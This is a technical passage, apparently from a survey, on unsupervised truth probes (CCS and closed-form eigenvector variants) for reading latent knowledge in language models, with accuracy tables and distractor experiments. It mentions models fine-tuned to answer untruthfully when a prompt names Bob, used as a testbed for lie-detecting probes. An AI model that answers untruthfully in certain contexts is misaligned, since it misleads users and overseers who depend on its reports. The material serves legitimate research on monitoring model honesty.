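Removing the direction that CCS finds lowers accuracy by about one point, whereas removing the mean difference makes all 20 probes fail at once. Both CCS and supervised probes then score about 50%.

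Roger's toy example in the discussion of the post shows how both results can hold. Suppose activations have 20 entries, with every true text at $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ and every false text at $(-1, -1, \ldots, -1)$. A probe that reads any single entry classifies every text correctly, so there are 20 perfect probes at right angles to one another. The mean difference points along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, and removing that direction moves every text to the origin, where no probe can tell them apart. Removing only a single entry leaves 19 perfect probes.

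The example also shows that reading a feature and erasing it are different tasks. A classifier only needs a direction that separates the two groups, while erasing the feature requires the direction in which the groups are displaced from each other. Schouten and Bloem draw the same distinction and show that the two directions coincide only if no other feature correlates with the one of interest. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vectors that represent and read a feature can be almost at right angles, but not if both have lengths close to one.

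The removal experiment provides less information about language models than it may seem to. Alex Mennen, commenting on Roger's post, showed that a direction of this kind exists for any feature that a linear function computes exactly. If the feature is $v^\top x + c$ and the data have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the direction is $\Sigma v$. Any vector $w$ at right angles to it satisfies $w^\top \Sigma v = 0$, so $w^\top x$ is uncorrelated with the feature. Another commenter generated artificial data with two separate dimensions that each predicted the label, and removing the mean difference again left no accurate linear classifier. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model with one truth-like feature from a model with several that match the same labels. Roger accepted that the effect was not specific to neural networks but noted that it is not universal, since outliers can shift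 a mean enough that some classifiers remain accurate after the removal.

### When different directions give the same answers

In a reply to Roger's post, Burns argued that the number of accurate directions matters less than the number of functionally different ones. If 20 orthogonal probes sort statements into roughly the same true and false groups, they are equivalent for Burns's purposes. Many boundaries can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, and Burns's best guess was that this explained the 20 probes.

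Suppose two probes have a cosine of 0.4 and the data are isotropic, meaning spread equally in all directions. The probes' boundaries meet at 66.4 degrees, and the probes disagree only about points between those boundaries. These points make up $66.4/180$, or 37%, of the data. The probes agree on the other 63%, so by this measure they would be quite different classifiers.

Now suppose that each of them is 95% accurate on the same questions. They can disagree about a question only if one of them gets it wrong. Each is wrong about 5% of the questions, so they disagree on at most 10% and agree on at least 90%. For any two probes with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the share of questions on which they agree satisfies

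$$a_1 + a_2 - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a_1 - a_2|$$

There is no contradiction between 63% and 90%, because activations are far from isotropic. Cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including the many along which the activations hardly vary and which therefore have almost no effect on the answers. A better measure weights the dimensions by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the data:

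$$\cos_\Sigma(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \frac{\theta_1^\top \Sigma\, \theta_2}{\sqrt{\theta_1^\top \Sigma\, \theta_1}\,\sqrt{\theta_2^\top \Sigma\, \theta_2}}$$

Suppose the two probes share a component along a truth direction with a variance of 100, and the rest of each probe points in an unrelated direction with a variance of 1. If their ordinary cosine is 0.4, their weighted cosine is $40/40.6$, or 0.985. On Gaussian data, they would agree on about 94.5% of examples.

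In Fry and colleagues' results for DeBERTa on IMDB, CCS scored 95.5% and the top principal component of the differences scored 95.0%, so the two classifiers must agree on at least 90.5% of the test questions. Their directions were still nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.06 between the principal component and the CCS probes. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a 2026 paper on how models handle conflicting instructions, reports that three standard supervised probes also pointed in clearly different directions. It describes them as equivalent classifiers, but their best balanced accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, so they are a weaker example of classifiers that perform alike but have different directions.

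*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the ordinary cosine can mislead. It compares truth probes from different domains in an 8,192-dimensional space where the data effectively occupy fewer than 100 dimensions. The covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe performed on another domain, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) used the weighted measure to compare five refits of a detector for computer-generated images. The overall decision boundary was reproducible, but the individual axes in an eight-part version were not.

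So Burns is right that when two probes are both accurate on the questions at hand, the angle between them is a poor guide to whether their answers to those questions differ. But the argument does not cover several other cases.

Two moderately accurate probes can disagree on many questions. If both have 70% accuracy, which is common for CCS, they may agree on as few as 40% of the questions. Seeds that differ in accuracy must also differ in their answers. On snli at the answer word, Schouten and Bloem's worst run scored 49% and their best 90%. These two runs are functionally different, since they agree on at most 59% of the questions, or 61% after reversing the weaker probe's sign.

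Two probes that agree on film reviews can also disagree on new questions, such as scientific claims, if the activations for those claims vary along directions in which the probes differ. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* accordingly computes the weighted cosine with the covariance of the test data, so the similarity of two probes can change from one domain to another. Burns answered worries about generalisation by arguing that CCS needs no labels, so researchers can include the hard questions in its training data. That would remove the shift between training and test, but without labels nobody would know how accurate the probes were on the hard questions, and the 90% guarantee depends on knowing that accuracy.

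A researcher could still count how often two probes agree on those questions without using labels. Fry and colleagues suggest measuring this agreement in future work. High agreement would show that the choice of seed hardly affects the answers, but the answers could still be wrong, as the stable but useless direction on RTE shows.

The direction itself matters to anyone who wants to change or erase a feature inside the model. Burns agreed that CCS is a poor tool for removal experiments and suggested a possible improvement, which is to divide the texts into two groups by their CCS predictions and take the difference between the group means. This would approximate Roger's mean difference without needing labels, if the predictions were mostly right.

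Burns also took the removal result as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature, but the artificial data with two predictive dimensions count against this. Only questions on which accurate probes give different answers can settle the disagreement with Roger, and neither the angles nor the removal experiment can identify such questions.

### How the findings fit together

Roger's report of stable directions and Schouten and Bloem's report of unstable accuracies are largely compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of dataset. Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%, and claimed stable directions only for those where CCS was also accurate. The closest counterparts in Schouten and Bloem's study are cities, amazon and the other datasets on which every seed did well. Snli and ent_bank are harder to place. CCS reached 90% or more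 on them with some seeds, so Llama-2-7b's activations clearly separate true from false there, but it missed the separation with other seeds. CCS can therefore be unreliable even when a very accurate direction exists, because other directions may satisfy the loss about as well.

The models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and studies of newer models have reported little about the effect of starting weights. Canavan and colleagues ran CCS on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but they compared methods and datasets, not seeds. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* applied CCS to Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, among others, to separate harmful statements from safe ones. It averages results over 10 training runs, but its plotted confidence intervals show the spread across layers rather than across runs.

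*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained supervised probes on 11 newer models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of the 11. The seeds changed the split between training and test data, not the starting weights, and the probes used labels, so the result does not apply to CCS. Even with labels, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B when the probes were tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on.

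## Probes computed in closed form

CCS depends on its seed because gradient descent starts from random weights. Schouten and Bloem removed the random start by replacing the CCS loss with a matrix problem that standard software solves directly. The same activations then always give the same direction, apart from its sign.

The two halves of a contrast pair should cancel along a truth direction when added, but they also cancel along any direction in which the activations hardly vary. The confidence loss only partly prevents this trivial solution, so Schouten and Bloem concluded that the sum should be small relative to the variation in the activations.

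### Sums, differences and eigenvectors

Let $X^+$ be a matrix with one row per question, holding the normalised "Yes" activations, and let $X^-$ hold the "No" activations. The sum $C = X^+ + X^-$ keeps what the two texts have in common, such as their topic. The difference $D = X^+ - X^-$ keeps what sets them apart. Multiplying out gives

$$C^\top C = S + K, \qquad D^\top D = S - K$$

$$S = X^{+\top}X^+ + X^{-\top}X^-, \qquad K = X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+$$

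For a unit vector $w$, $w^\top S w$ measures how much the activations vary along $w$. The number $w^\top K w$ is negative when the two halves of a pair tend to lie on opposite sides of zero.

The difference version (difference-relative contrast, or DRC) subtracts the variation of the data from the variation of the sums or the differences, then solves for eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.

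$$(C^\top C - S)\,w = \lambda w \;\Rightarrow\; Kw = \lambda w$$

$$(D^\top D - S)\,w = \mu w \;\Rightarrow\; -Kw = \mu w$$

Both problems have the same eigenvectors, with $\mu = -\lambda$, so the direction along which summing removes the most variation comes last in one list and first in the other.

The ratio version (ratio-relative contrast, or RRC) divides instead of subtracting:

$$C^\top C\,w = \lambda S w, \qquad D^\top D\,w = \mu S w$$

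Since $C^\top C + D^\top D = 2S$, the two eigenvalues for each direction sum to 2, so the order is reversed here too. The ratio $\mu$ is 2 where the halves are exact opposites, 1 where they are unrelated, and 0 where they are identical.

Suppose activations have two entries, one for topic and one for truth. Four questions give the pairs $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$; $(3,-1)$ and $(3,1)$; $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$; and $(-3,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. Topic accounts for nine times as much variation as truth, with $S = \mathrm{diag}(72, 8)$. The sums vary only in topic and the differences only in truth, so $C^\top C = \mathrm{diag}(144, 0)$ and $D^\top D = \mathrm{diag}(0, 16)$. Using the differences, DRC gives topic an eigenvalue of −72 and truth an eigenvalue of 8, while RRC gives them 0 and 2, so both versions choose truth.

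The DRC direction also defines the mirror that minimizes the total squared distance between the "Yes" activations and the reflections of their "No" partners. The shared eigenvectors limit the method, because the sums and the differences give the same direction. Schouten and Bloem had hoped to use the sums to find the direction that best separates true from false, and the differences to find the direction that displaces one into the other.

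CRC-TPC also has a closed-form solution, the top eigenvector of $D^\top D$, with no correction for $S$. If $s$ is the variation along a direction and $\mu$ is the ratio for that direction, CRC-TPC maximises $\mu s$, DRC maximises $(\mu - 1)s$ and RRC maximises $\mu$. The table gives scores for three invented directions.

| Direction | $s$ | $\mu$ | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20 | 1.9 | 38 | 18 | 1.9 |
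| Prominent feature, mostly shared by the two halves | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | −50 | 0.5 |
| Prominent feature, somewhat opposed in the two halves | 100 | 1.3 | 130 | 30 | 1.3 |

CRC-TPC ranks both prominent features above truth. DRC ranks the shared feature below truth but still ranks the somewhat opposed one above it, because DRC's score is measured in units of variance. Only RRC ranks truth first.

RRC has a different weakness, which appears when a dataset has no more pairs than the activations have dimensions (4,096 in Llama-2-7b). There is then generally a direction along which every sum is exactly zero even though the activations vary. That direction has a perfect ratio on the training data regardless of what it encodes. To use the ratio safely on a small dataset, a researcher has to drop the low-variance directions first or add a small constant to the diagonal of $S$.

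### Accuracy compared with CCS

Schouten and Bloem tested both versions on the nine datasets and two token positions they had used for CCS. DRC, RRC and CRC-TPC all came within about a percentage point of the median CCS run on five datasets at the answer word (comparisons, sp_en_trans, cities, amazon and imdb) and on two at the full stop (sp_en_trans and imdb). The table gives the other results, in per cent.

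| Dataset and token | CCS: min / median / max | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ent_bank, answer word | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| snli, answer word | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| copa, answer word | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| rte, answer word | 46 / 50 / 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| comparisons, full stop | 92 / 92 / 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| cities, full stop | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
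| amazon, full stop | 92 / 93 / 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| ent_bank, full stop | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| snli, full stop | 81 / 85 / 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| copa, full stop | 47 / 47 / 52 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| rte, full stop | 45 / 57 / 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

Where the CCS seeds disagree, DRC and RRC score above the worst seeds but below the best. On ent_bank at the full stop, they score about 90%, far above the worst seed and a few points below the median. On snli at the answer word, RRC scores 13 points below the median seed. In both cases, a researcher would do better with CCS if they could recognise a good run, but might reasonably prefer a closed-form probe if they had to pick one run at random.

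CRC-TPC falls close to chance on three datasets at the full stop, even though every CCS seed scores at least 92% there. The truth direction appears in lower-ranked principal components of the differences. The second scores 97% on cities and 92% on amazon, and the fourth scores 94% on comparisons. Schouten and Bloem suggest that the top component for these datasets is a direction with high overall variance. Correcting for $S$ solves the problem on all three.

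Such failures are hard to see in the averages that Burns and colleagues published. Over five models, CRC-TPC averaged 70.1% and CCS 71.2%. On a sixth model, T0, which they left out of the average because its training data overlapped with the tests, CRC-TPC scored 65% and CCS 78%. A variant that looks for a direction with two clusters, instead of the one with the most variance, scored 79% on T0, so high variance was a poor guide to truth in that model. But CRC-TPC beat CCS by almost four points on RoBERTa, and in Fry and colleagues' results on BoolQ, a nearly identical method beat CCS by 26 points.

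### VINC-S

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked on a closed-form probe in 2023 and published it in 2024 as VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision). One aim was robustness, because CCS could vary so much between runs that finding a good probe might take many attempts.

VINC-S starts by splitting the CRC-TPC objective into two parts, which correspond to $S$ and $-K$. The first rewards variance and the second rewards negative covariance between the two halves of a pair, which is a form of negation consistency. EleutherAI then added two more terms. One favours directions that give paraphrases of a statement similar scores, and the other, which is optional, uses labelled examples. The weighted sum of all four is

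$$w^\top\left[\alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right]w$$

For $w$ of length one, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximises this expression, so VINC-S needs no random restarts. It still needs labels to determine the sign.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark, a set of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions Bob and to answer truthfully when it mentions Alice. They fitted probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648. A supervised probe based on the difference between class means scored 0.63, and the plain mixture of variance and negation consistency scored 0.611. The researchers called all the effects small and the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

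To their surprise, the variance term was important, while the negation-consistency term hurt performance on average across layers. This seems to conflict with DRC, which drops the variance term and keeps only negation consistency. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show which choice is better in general. EleutherAI measured transfer to harder questions in untruthful contexts, whereas Schouten and Bloem tested each probe on the kind of data used to fit it. The variance term probably helps when truth is among the most prominent features of the differences, and hurts when something else is more prominent.

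### Reading the eigenvalues

A CCS run produces one direction, whereas an eigenproblem produces a full set, each with an eigenvalue that measures its contrast. Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest DRC eigenvalues for each dataset at the answer word. If the pairs differ in a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be well above the others, as it is on amazon. On copa the first two stand out, and on snli the values decline gradually. CCS is unreliable on the datasets with the flatter spectra.

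This fits the previous section's suggestion that several directions satisfy the CCS loss about equally well on the unstable datasets. The evidence covers only nine datasets and one layer of one model, and Schouten and Bloem compared the spectra by eye, without measuring flatness numerically. A dominant eigenvalue shows only that the pairs isolate one feature, which may not be truth.

Copa shows what the spectrum can add to an accuracy score. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, and the model has to pick the more plausible one. For example, it might have to decide whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. Each contrast pair repeats the question, once followed by "choice 1" and once by "choice 2". DRC's first eigenvector scores 53% at the answer word, close to guessing, but the best CCS seed reaches 68%, which suggests that the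 model represents something about the right answer.

Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values along the first eigenvector to find out what it represented. In one question, a host serves dinner to some guests. The option in which the guests go hungry has a value of 3.2, and the option in which they are gracious has −2.3. In another, a man cuts into a queue. Confronting him has a value of 2.3, and smiling at him has −2.9. The unpleasant outcome has the high value in both questions, although it is implausible in the first and plausible in the second. Pairs with little emotional contrast, such as a car accelerating or its door opening after someone presses the pedal, have values near zero.

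The first eigenvector therefore seems to encode sentiment. The second predicts the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best of the 30 CCS seeds. The second principal component of the plain differences reaches 71%. Many of the CCS seeds may have ended up on or near the sentiment direction. That would explain their median accuracy of 55%, but Schouten and Bloem did not compare the directions.

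The sentiment reading is based on a few extreme examples, and the researchers did not check it against sentiment labels. Still, someone could arrive at it without any labels by reading the texts and noticing a pattern, whereas showing that the second eigenvector tracks truth required truth labels. Without labels, a researcher would know that copa contains two strong contrasts and could probably recognise sentiment as one of them, but would have to argue that the other was truth.

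### The same method on a new sample

A closed form gives the same result each time for the same activations. A new sample of questions changes the matrix, and the top eigenvector may then turn. How far it can turn depends on the gap between the first two eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a bound that for the top eigenvector becomes

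$$\sin\angle(\hat{v}_1, v_1) \;\le\; \frac{2\lVert E\rVert}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

Here $v_1$ is the original top eigenvector, $\hat{v}_1$ is the new one, and $E$ is the change in the matrix. The norm $\lVert E\rVert$ is the greatest length a vector of length one can have after $E$ is applied to it.

Suppose the top eigenvalue is 10 and a new sample changes the matrix by $\lVert E\rVert = 0.5$. If the second eigenvalue is 2, the gap is 8 and the sine of the angle between the old and new directions is at most $1/8$, so the direction turns by no more than 7.2 degrees. If the second eigenvalue is 9.4, the gap is only 0.6 and the bound on the sine is 1.67, which doesn't limit how far the direction can turn because a sine never exceeds 1.

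With the narrow gap, a new sample can change which direction comes first. It might lower the first eigenvalue to 9.5 and raise the second to 9.9, and the top direction would then turn 90 degrees to the former second direction. With the wide gap, the same change would give eigenvalues of 9.5 and 2.5, and the top direction would stay the same. Changes that mix the two directions turn the top one part of the way, by about 4 degrees with the wide gap and up to 30 with the narrow one. On a dataset like copa, where two eigenvalues stand out together, the top direction could in principle be sentiment in one sample and truth in another.

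More data helps only slowly. If the matrix is an average over pairs, the typical size of $E$ falls in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Getting the 7.2-degree guarantee with the narrow gap would take about 180 times as many pairs, assuming the new questions are of the same kind in the same proportions. Canavan and colleagues fitted CRC-TPC and CCS to solutions of school mathematics problems. Both methods did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were, and collecting more correct solutions would not fix this.

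An example from text statistics shows how much the gap between eigenvalues matters in practice. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) compares two versions of *On the Origin of Species* that differ in about 1% of their tokens. The first three principal components were almost identical in the two versions, with cosines of at least 0.997. The sixth had an eigenvalue of 0.600, close to its neighbours at 0.680 and 0.564. It rotated by 8.5 degrees, which reduced a statistic computed along it from 1.90 to 1.25.

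For truth directions, the evidence on new samples is mixed. Vicidomini computed an axis from 250 pairs of factual statements in each of 14 small models and repeated the cross-validation with five different splits. The standard deviation of the AUROC was at most 0.005, but this was a weak test because the splits all drew on the same 250 pairs. An earlier experiment drew new pairs for eight categories of fact and fitted a separate axis to each category. Over six draws, the strength of the alignment between the axes hardly changed. The signs of the axes were less stable, and in three draws the signed pattern ran against the original one. Vicidomini had set each sign from the category's own labelled pairs, where the margin was sometimes small. The problem did not recur in a later study that used 33 categories and set the signs from the agreement between axes.

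A stable first direction can also be the wrong one. Vicidomini also pooled affirmative and negated statements in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.157 with the direction that separates true from false in both kinds of statement, and 0.959 with a direction along which the difference between true and false reverses when a statement is negated. A probe that follows the leading direction will tend to get negated statements wrong whenever it gets affirmative ones right. Schouten and Bloem, however, ran a similar test on cities with Llama-2-7b, using a wider set of pairs, and found that the first eigenvector separated true from false. The second tracked whether the claim was true before negation, and the third tracked negation.

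A closed-form probe gives the same answer whatever the seed, but whether that answer is truth depends on the model and the data. When CCS gives different results across seeds, the researcher can tell that something is wrong. A closed-form probe that has found sentiment instead of truth gives no such sign, because it produces the same confident labels on every run.

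## Distracting features that capture some or all runs

The sentiment direction in copa got into the results by accident, but Farquhar and colleagues studied distractors deliberately. They proved that the CCS loss can be as low for any yes-or-no feature of the questions as it is for truth. They then added their own features to the data and recorded the result for each of 50 seeds.

### What the loss allows

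The first theorem concerns any feature $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. For a set of film reviews, $h$ might be 1 for reviews of more than 100 words and 0 for shorter ones. Consider a probe with the outputs

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

For a long review, this probe gives 1 to the text that ends in "positive" and 0 to the text that ends in "negative". For a short review, it does the opposite. The two outputs always sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. No probe can have a lower loss, because neither term can be negative. The averaged answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))] = h(q_i)$, so the probe sorts reviews by length yet has the same loss as a perfect truth probe.

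The second theorem starts from any probe $p$, whatever its loss, and any set of target answers $g$. On questions where the probe's answer already matches $g$, both outputs stay the same. On the others, each output is replaced with one minus itself. This changes the averaged answer $\tilde{p}$ to $1 - \tilde{p}$, which reverses the classification unless $\tilde{p}$ is exactly 0.5. The consistency loss for the pair stays the same, because it depends only on how far the two outputs are from summing to one. If the old outputs sum to $1 + e$, the new ones sum to $2 - (1 + e) = 1 - e$, and the loss is $e^2$ in both cases.

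The symmetric confidence loss depends on the smallest of $p(x_i^+)$, $p(x_i^-)$, $1 - p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$, and the replacement only reorders these four numbers. So the new probe gives the answers $g$ and has exactly the same loss as the old one.

Reversing the sign of a probe flips the answer to every question. The theorem allows the same flip for any subset of the questions, so $n$ questions have $2^n$ possible sets of answers, all with the same loss.

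Both theorems assume that a probe can output any number for any text. A CCS probe is linear, so it may be unable to express a given feature, and its outputs can only approach 0 and 1. The theorems also don't show that training would find one of these probes. Farquhar and colleagues point out both limits and say that the outcome depends on inductive biases, the properties of the prompt, optimiser and model that make some features easier to learn than others.

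Requiring a probe to be linear restricts it only weakly when there are few training texts. If the activations have 4,096 entries and the training set has 600 pairs, a linear function can generally fit any yes-or-no feature that varies across those 600 questions. But a probe that had memorised an arbitrary feature would predict it no better than chance on new questions. A distractor can capture a probe's answers to new questions only if the model's activations represent it in a usable form, which has to be tested by experiment.

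Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a stricter loss, enforcing more of the logical rules that truth obeys than the one about negation, would not be enough to rule out distracting features. One such feature is being both true and commonly believed. The probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it lacks it sum to one, just as they do for truth. Requiring a probe to obey all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties, but many others would remain, including being believed by most people.

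Burns suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that there may be many more, although neither side has a count. In their view, representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own.

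### How a distractor survives normalisation

CCS probes learned to sort questions by distractor words, such as "Banana", that researchers added to both halves of a contrast pair. This is puzzling because a probe that simply detected the word would give 1 to both texts and incur the maximum consistency loss.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that this can happen because a model may represent a combination of two features along a separate direction. They cite earlier evidence that language models do so. Suppose, for example, that activations have three entries. The first is 1 if the text ends in the label "positive" and −1 if the label is "negative". The second is 1 if the question was given the word "Banana" and −1 if it was given "Shed". The third is the product of the first two.

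| Text | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative, Banana | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive, Shed | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative, Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

Normalisation removes the label, and subtracting the "negative" text from the "positive" one then removes the word but leaves the product. The difference is (0, 0, 2) for every Banana question and (0, 0, −2) for every Shed question, so a probe that uses the third entry separates the two words perfectly, with confident and consistent outputs.

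Truth has the same form in this task. A text is true if its label matches the review's sentiment, so truth is the product of label and sentiment. The way the pairs are built therefore gives truth no advantage over a planted word. Only a difference in how strongly the model represents the two products can favour truth.

### Fifty seeds with a planted distractor

Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL (T5-11B with further training to follow instructions). Their main datasets were IMDb, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (choosing a text's topic from two options). For each dataset, they compared an ordinary prompt with one that contained a distractor. They fitted CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means with 50 seeds each and plotted every run.

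The first experiment added "Banana" to half of the questions, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On IMDb with Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews' sentiment well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with them. CRC-TPC and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. A substantial number of CCS seeds also identified the word, with 100% accuracy, while the rest found neither the word nor the sentiment.

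On DBpedia, the CCS seeds split more cleanly, with some finding the correct topic and others the added word. CRC-TPC and k-means predicted the topic well. In a plot of Chinchilla's activations, the top principal component corresponded to the correct choice and the second to the added word.

The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the CCS seeds no longer split. Nearly all of them predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment, as did the other methods. Results were similar at the other layers tested. The paper notes that these probes may not represent an opinion at all, since a probe that only detected whether the label repeated the word given as Alice's opinion would produce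 the same answers.

In the third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion about the text being classified. The prompt showed three worked examples from DBpedia in which she answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and it explained that she avoids the word "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and most of the others gave the right one. The probes did well on the remaining topics, so the errors were not a general failure. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the right answer on company texts too.

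| Distractor (Chinchilla) | CCS seeds | CRC-TPC and k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Random word, IMDb | Split: many follow the word, none find sentiment | Follow the word |
| Random word, DBpedia | Split between the word and the correct topic | Mostly find the correct topic |
| Stated opinion, IMDb | Nearly all follow Alice | Follow Alice |
| Implied opinion, DBpedia company texts | Almost half follow Alice | Mostly find the correct topic |

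Instruction tuning made the probes harder to distract. Random words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL than on the other models, although some CCS seeds still tracked the words. A single statement of Alice's opinion captured probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but not on T5-FLAN-XXL. When the prompt repeated the opinion five times, most of the unsupervised probes on T5-FLAN-XXL tracked it too, with CCS again varying by seed. The implied opinion had no visible effect on T5-FLAN-XXL's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, because companies versus other topics was the second most prominent grouping in the model's activations and could easily have been the first. The comparison also rests on a single pair of models.

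### When seeds split and when they agree

A toy calculation suggests why one distractor splits the seeds and another captures nearly all of them. Suppose the two halves of each pair are exact opposites that differ in only two independent features, truth with strength $a$ and a distractor with strength $b$. A probe without a constant term has a weight $u$ on truth and a weight $v$ on the distractor. It follows truth if $|au| > |bv|$ and the distractor if $|au| < |bv|$. At the boundary between the two, the contributions cancel on half of the questions and the probe outputs 0.5 for them, which the confidence loss penalises. Small gradient steps therefore lead away from the boundary, and each run stays on the side where it started. If both starting weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the share of runs that end on truth is

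$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a}{b}$$

The table shows what this gives when a run on truth scores 100% and a run on the distractor scores 50%.

| Strength of truth relative to the distractor | Runs that find truth | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 97% | 12 points |
| 2 | 70% | 85% | 23 points |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 1/2 | 30% | 65% | 23 points |
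| 1/10 | 6% | 53% | 12 points |

The standard deviation across seeds is largest when the two features are equally strong, and it falls by the same amount whichever one dominates. Low variance therefore shows that one feature is much easier to find than the rest, but it does not show that this feature is the right one.

CRC-TPC, by contrast, always takes the direction of greatest variance, so in the toy setting every run finds the stronger feature, even if its advantage is only 1%. That matches the results on DBpedia, where CRC-TPC and k-means varied less than CCS and were mostly right. They also varied less on IMDb with random words, but there they were consistently wrong.

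Some IMDb seeds found neither the word nor the sentiment, which shows that real activations contain many more than two features. Farquhar and colleagues also judged how prominent a feature was from plots of the top three principal components and did not measure it separately. Calling a feature prominent only because the probes found it would be circular. A stronger test would use labels to measure how much variance each feature accounts for, then use that to predict the share of seeds that find it.

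Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answers. Two independent classifiers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ would agree on a share $a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$ of the questions, which is 68% if both are 80% accurate. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent classifiers with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency loss contributes little, and that future methods built on other principles may be open to the same distractors. The second conclusion is less secure, because two methods that both find truth would also tend to fail on the same hard questions.

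### Distractors in more natural data

A method that fails on these prompts might still work on ordinary ones. Real data don't end in random words like "Banana" or "Shed", as Farquhar and colleagues concede, and their description of Alice as an expert whom everyone copies is hardly neutral either.

Some of the effects are also weaker in other models. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments with 50 probes per setting, mainly on Mistral-7B. The random words were as damaging as before. With Alice's stated opinion, CCS averaged only 56% accuracy on sentiment, but few of the probes followed Alice, so most had found neither the sentiment nor her opinion. Probes on other models followed Alice more often, though less often than Chinchilla's.

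The implied opinion did not capture any probes in the three models Laurito and colleagues tried. CRC-TPC scored 100% on company texts with Mistral-7B. The models had nevertheless learned Alice's habit. When they completed the prompt themselves, accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. The probes did what unsupervised probes are meant to do, recovering the right answer while the model's own output imitated a character who was wrong. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the results differ from Chinchilla's because smaller models represent Alice's view less prominently.

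Distractors can also appear without anyone planting them. In the DBpedia experiment, CCS probes on T5-11B scored about 60% on most topics and much better on companies, even with the ordinary prompt. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the probes had mostly learned whether a text was about a company. That feature divided the data evenly only because the researchers had drawn half of their texts from the company category.

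#### Statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA-30b, an early Llama model with 60 layers. They used plain statements about science and companies, each paired with its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a low loss in every training run, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The table gives detailed results for three layers. About half of the statements in each group are true, so a truth probe's outputs should average about 0.5 in both.

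| Layer | CCS loss | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2% |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8% |
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2% |

At layers 60 and 56, the probes had learned which sentence contained the negation, the difference normalisation is supposed to hide. At layer 52 they reached a low loss in some other way, but their accuracy was no better than chance.

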